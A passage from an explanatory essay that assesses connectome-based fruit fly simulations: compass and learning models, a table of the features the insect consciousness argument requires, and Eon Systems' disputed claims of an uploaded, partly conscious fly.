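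A ready-made body makes such tests less informative, because its controllers can turn even a badly timed command into a clean step. Carboncopies would therefore examine the neurons directly. It would also check whether the model changes state as a fly does and has the memories of the individual fly that was imaged.

Flies learn about smells largely by weakening synapses in the mushroom bodies, but a connectome shows how many synapses there are, not how strong they are. Unless learning also changes the number or visible size of the synapses, the map will be missing most of what the fly learnt. To test this, researchers could train a fly to avoid one smell before mapping its brain, then see whether the model avoids it too.

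There is still no agreed standard for judging how faithful an emulation is. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that combine predictions of neural activity, behaviour in a body and responses to interference. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of their survey, describes a comparison of 12 landmark simulations, which were strong on connectivity but weak on checks against behaviour. In March 2026, Eon Systems announced it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations, but it doesn't appear to have published one. Carboncopies is preparing a Brain Emulation Challenge with a similar purpose.

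The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that scientists could recreate the brain function of a small animal within several years. Doing so depends mostly on experiments, because scientists mainly lack data about what neurons do.

### Can a model keep track of its heading?

Modellers have studied the fly's compass more than any other part of the insect argument. *From Synapses to Dynamics* (Duan, Dong and Fiete, 2025) started from the compass's measured wiring, which is much less regular than the ring in a textbook model. It used machine learning to estimate the synapse strengths, thresholds and response times that the connectome leaves out, with one set for each type of cell instead of separate values for every neuron and synapse.

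With those few adjustments, the network held a heading and updated it correctly at a range of turning speeds. So the wiring needs some tuning before it works as a compass, but the tuning can be fairly coarse. The researchers also removed cell types from the model one by one to see what each contributes.

The wiring matters. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu 2026) compared the real compass circuit with rewired versions while varying the unknown physiological settings. Only the real wiring produced a lasting patch of activity, even when each version had its own best settings.

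However, a model can track heading accurately and still be fragile. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* describes networks trained on the compass wiring of four flies. After 40 time steps, their headings were off by 0.3 to 1.6°. Making every connection 1% stronger or weaker raised the error to between 10 and 28°.

A simple calculation shows how a small change can do this. To store any heading, the network must preserve the difference between one heading and the next. Suppose the difference between two nearby headings is multiplied by $\lambda$ at each step:

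$$\Delta_{40} = \lambda^{40}\,\Delta_0$$

If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, two headings 30° apart stay 30° apart. If $\lambda$ is 0.99, they are only about 20° apart after 40 steps, and if it is 0.98, about 13°. As the gap shrinks, it becomes harder to tell from the network's activity which heading it was given. A 1% change in the connections needn't change $\lambda$ by exactly 1%, but it moves the network away from the precise setting it reached in training.

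The networks' trained settings also failed when the researchers applied them to another fly's wiring. The typical error was 82 to 92°, about the same as the 90° expected from guessing. The networks even did badly on a version of the same fly's map that kept some weak connections the original had filtered out. Adding noise during training made them more robust but less accurate.

A living fly's compass presumably copes with changes of 1%, since no two flies have identical wiring and synapses are never perfectly steady. In recordings from flies in darkness, the compass drifts gradually. The fragile networks therefore seem to work differently from the compass in real flies. The network by Duan, Dong and Fiete, which they trained differently and describe as robust, may be an exception. Testing it with the same 1% changes would help show whether the fragility comes from the wiring or the training.

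The compass models simulate at most a few hundred neurons, in isolation from the circuits for hunger, smell and leg movement. None of this work puts a heading signal into a whole virtual fly.

### Can a model learn what a smell is worth?

Minnick and colleagues came closer to a complete fly when they added learning to their untrained model of a female's brain and nerve cord. They let a punishment signal weaken the synapses between the Kenyon cells of the mushroom bodies and some of the output neurons. Before training, every virtual fly walked to the source of an odour. After the odour was paired with punishment, the flies turned away, and none of the 20 reached the source.

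But the flies avoided the odour just as thoroughly after punishment alone, because most of the Kenyon cells kept firing even without an odour. Weakening one class of synapse in the smell pathway, which had already made the learning more specific to one odour, fixed this problem too. After this change, flies that had received the odour and the punishment together avoided the odour, while all 20 that had received only the punishment still walked to it.

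This improves on a model whose connections never change. But the punishment still came from the researchers, not from the model's own dopamine neurons, and the turn still came from the researchers' steering rule. That rule multiplies the difference in odour between the fly's left and right by the balance of the mushroom bodies' output. Removing the mushroom bodies stopped the fly from approaching odours but didn't affect its walking, and setting that balance by hand fully restored the approach. In this task, the mushroom bodies gave the steering rule one number, which represents how attractive the smell is.

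Liu found a different problem with a mushroom-body model that had to learn 60 odours in sequence. Its performance depended on which kinds of Kenyon cell were active. α′β′ cells make up about 18% of the Kenyon cells in the map but, judging by imaging in living flies, about 44% of those that respond to odours. When their share of active cells was set to this realistic level, the model with the fly's own wiring failed to learn. Flies do learn, so the model is missing something, which modellers would not have noticed if they had adjusted the settings until it learnt.

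### Which features of the insect argument do the models have?

Klein and Barron's case for insect experience relies on a particular set of abilities, so it applies to a virtual fly only if the fly has them too. In the table, "unknown" means nobody appears to have tested or reported the feature in that model. The MaleCNS column covers the hobbyists' projects of September 2026, and the worm column covers OpenWorm and BAAIWorm.

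| Feature | Living fly | Shiu model | Eon's fly | MaleCNS demonstrations | Minnick and colleagues | Worm models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading signal | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Correction for self-motion | Yes, at least in vision | No, it has no body | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Learnt value | Yes | No | No | Attempted in the *Doom* fly, result unknown | Partly, with punishment supplied from outside | No |
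| Hunger and other internal states | Yes | No | No | Unknown | No | No |
| Choice in a common framework | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No, a written rule combines value and direction | No |
| Bodily feedback | Yes | No | Taste and touch | Varies, and most lack a full loop | Smell and approaching objects | None in OpenWorm, food concentration in BAAIWorm |

The unknown entries for heading could turn out to be "yes". The compass neurons are in the FlyWire map, so they are also in the Shiu model and Eon's fly, and someone could look for a moving patch of activity there. But the model gives every neuron the same properties, while Duan, Dong and Fiete had to estimate those properties for each cell type, so it would be surprising if the patch appeared without tuning.

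Eon's fly is even less likely to correct for self-motion. Its visual activity hardly affects its behaviour, so a mistake about whether the fly or the world had turned would make little difference.

The row for hunger shows the clearest failure, since Klein and Barron's theory depends on changing bodily needs. Eon's fly is never hungry. It responds to sugar the same way at the tenth slice of banana as at the first, because nothing in the model records that it has eaten. Minnick and colleagues list neuromodulation and spontaneous activity among their model's omissions, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included neuropeptides.

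Researchers still dispute whether living insects weigh their options in a common framework, so it is hard to say what a model would have to copy. A faithful emulation would avoid this difficulty because it would contain the framework if the fly does. A simplified model might lack the framework even if the fly has it, because the simplifications may have removed it.

Developers could quickly fill many of the gaps, for example by adding an energy level to stand in for hunger. But a program could have every feature in the table through hand-written rules and still work nothing like a fly, and Klein and Barron require a system to solve the animal's problem in the right way. Adding features by hand therefore does little to strengthen the case that a model has experience, even though missing features weaken it.

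### Is Eon's fly "conscious in a limited sense"?

Eon's public claims about the fly's experience became bolder within days. In the thread announcing the fly, Andregg wrote that nobody knows what its experience is but that Eon takes the possibility seriously, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* reports that when The Verge later asked whether he stood by the claim of an uploaded animal, he said that he and his collaborators think the fly is "conscious in a limited sense" and that it can smell, see and taste.

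Eon's own technical post supports only part of that. Taste affects the virtual fly's behaviour, but vision hardly does. The fly in the video finds its food by taste cues, and the post describes smell as something developers can add by activating the right neurons.

Even three working senses wouldn't show that Eon's fly has experiences. A smoke alarm detects smoke, but hardly anyone thinks it experiences the smell. Andregg would need a reason to think the fly's processing comes with experience. The insect argument could provide one, but the fly certainly has only one of the six features in the table, and only partly.

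According to Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading*, Eon also believes that a perfect digital copy of a brain's activity would be conscious. Many functionalists would agree. But this argument covers only perfect copies, and Andregg conceded to The Verge that the fly "isn't a perfect replica".

Mineault flatly denied that the virtual fly brains of September were conscious, and the table supports him under Klein and Barron's theory. He is more certain than the evidence warrants, because there is no accepted theory of which features consciousness requires. Someone who thinks that every nervous system has some dim experience, and that only organisation matters, might wonder whether even a crude model is conscious. But his claim is much better supported than the other, because the only evidence anyone has offered of experience in these models is that they respond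 to signals.

### Has anyone "uploaded" a fly?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch told The Verge that nobody should ever speak of an "uploaded animal". He said Eon is aiming to emulate the brain, which leaves out the rest of the animal. Tom McClelland, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, thinks that the biology matters to behaviour and that Eon has therefore at best uploaded part of the fly's mind, and thereby part of the fly.

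Birch's objection would apply even to a perfect brain emulation. McClelland is more generous, arguably too generous to this model. If the fly's mind includes its hunger, memories and way of choosing, there is little sign that any of these survived. The model does keep a set of pathways from taste and touch to particular output neurons, but it is doubtful that these count as part of a mind, since similar pathways in a person can work without awareness.

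Aran Nayebi, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objected that Eon had the connections between cells but not their strengths or the neurotransmitters involved. This is slightly unfair, since the Shiu model includes estimates of both. But the estimates are rough, and nobody measured either in the fly that supplied the map.

It is also unclear which fly Eon would have uploaded. The brain's wiring comes from one female, and the virtual body from an X-ray scan of another. Carboncopies notes that the visual model doesn't describe any individual, because its makers built it from a repeated template and trained it on a task. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for emulating an individual, an emulation's activity must resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's. Nobody recorded the FlyWire fly's brain activity before preserving it, so Eon couldn't run that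 test even with a much better model.

Andregg replies that there are "different levels" of uploading. The roadmap partly supports him, since it also describes a series of steps. But *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that if Eon's fly is a partial upload, so was the Shiu model before Eon gave it a body, and so is any model that uses a wiring diagram. The word would then not indicate how close a model is to the animal. Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon and heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. He later accused it of trying to steal a victory from the scientists who will one day earn it.

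"Simulation" is a more accurate word than "upload" for all the models in the table. "Upload" also suggests that an animal is now inside the computer, which can lead people to worry about how it is being treated.

Some people are uneasy even without believing that. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, Webb (2026) describes a nagging sense of wrongness about the September demonstrations, which by then included a fly that lives on a computer's desktop. He thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient and doesn't want the experiments to stop, but the lack of respect bothers him. The map comes from a living creature, and he sees a small chance that future sentient software will descend from it. He asks what people will do with a cat's connectome, or a human baby's, if they treat a fly's as a toy.

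Nothing in the table counts against Webb's argument, which is about the habits people form while the models are still crude and doesn't require the virtual fly to feel anything. He says he is guessing that sentient software might descend from a fly's wiring, but his worry about habits doesn't depend on that guess. The same worry would apply to living flies, which have a stronger claim to respect than any of their simulations. Webb acknowledges that researchers have bred and anaesthetised countless millions of living flies, for both serious and frivolous purposes.
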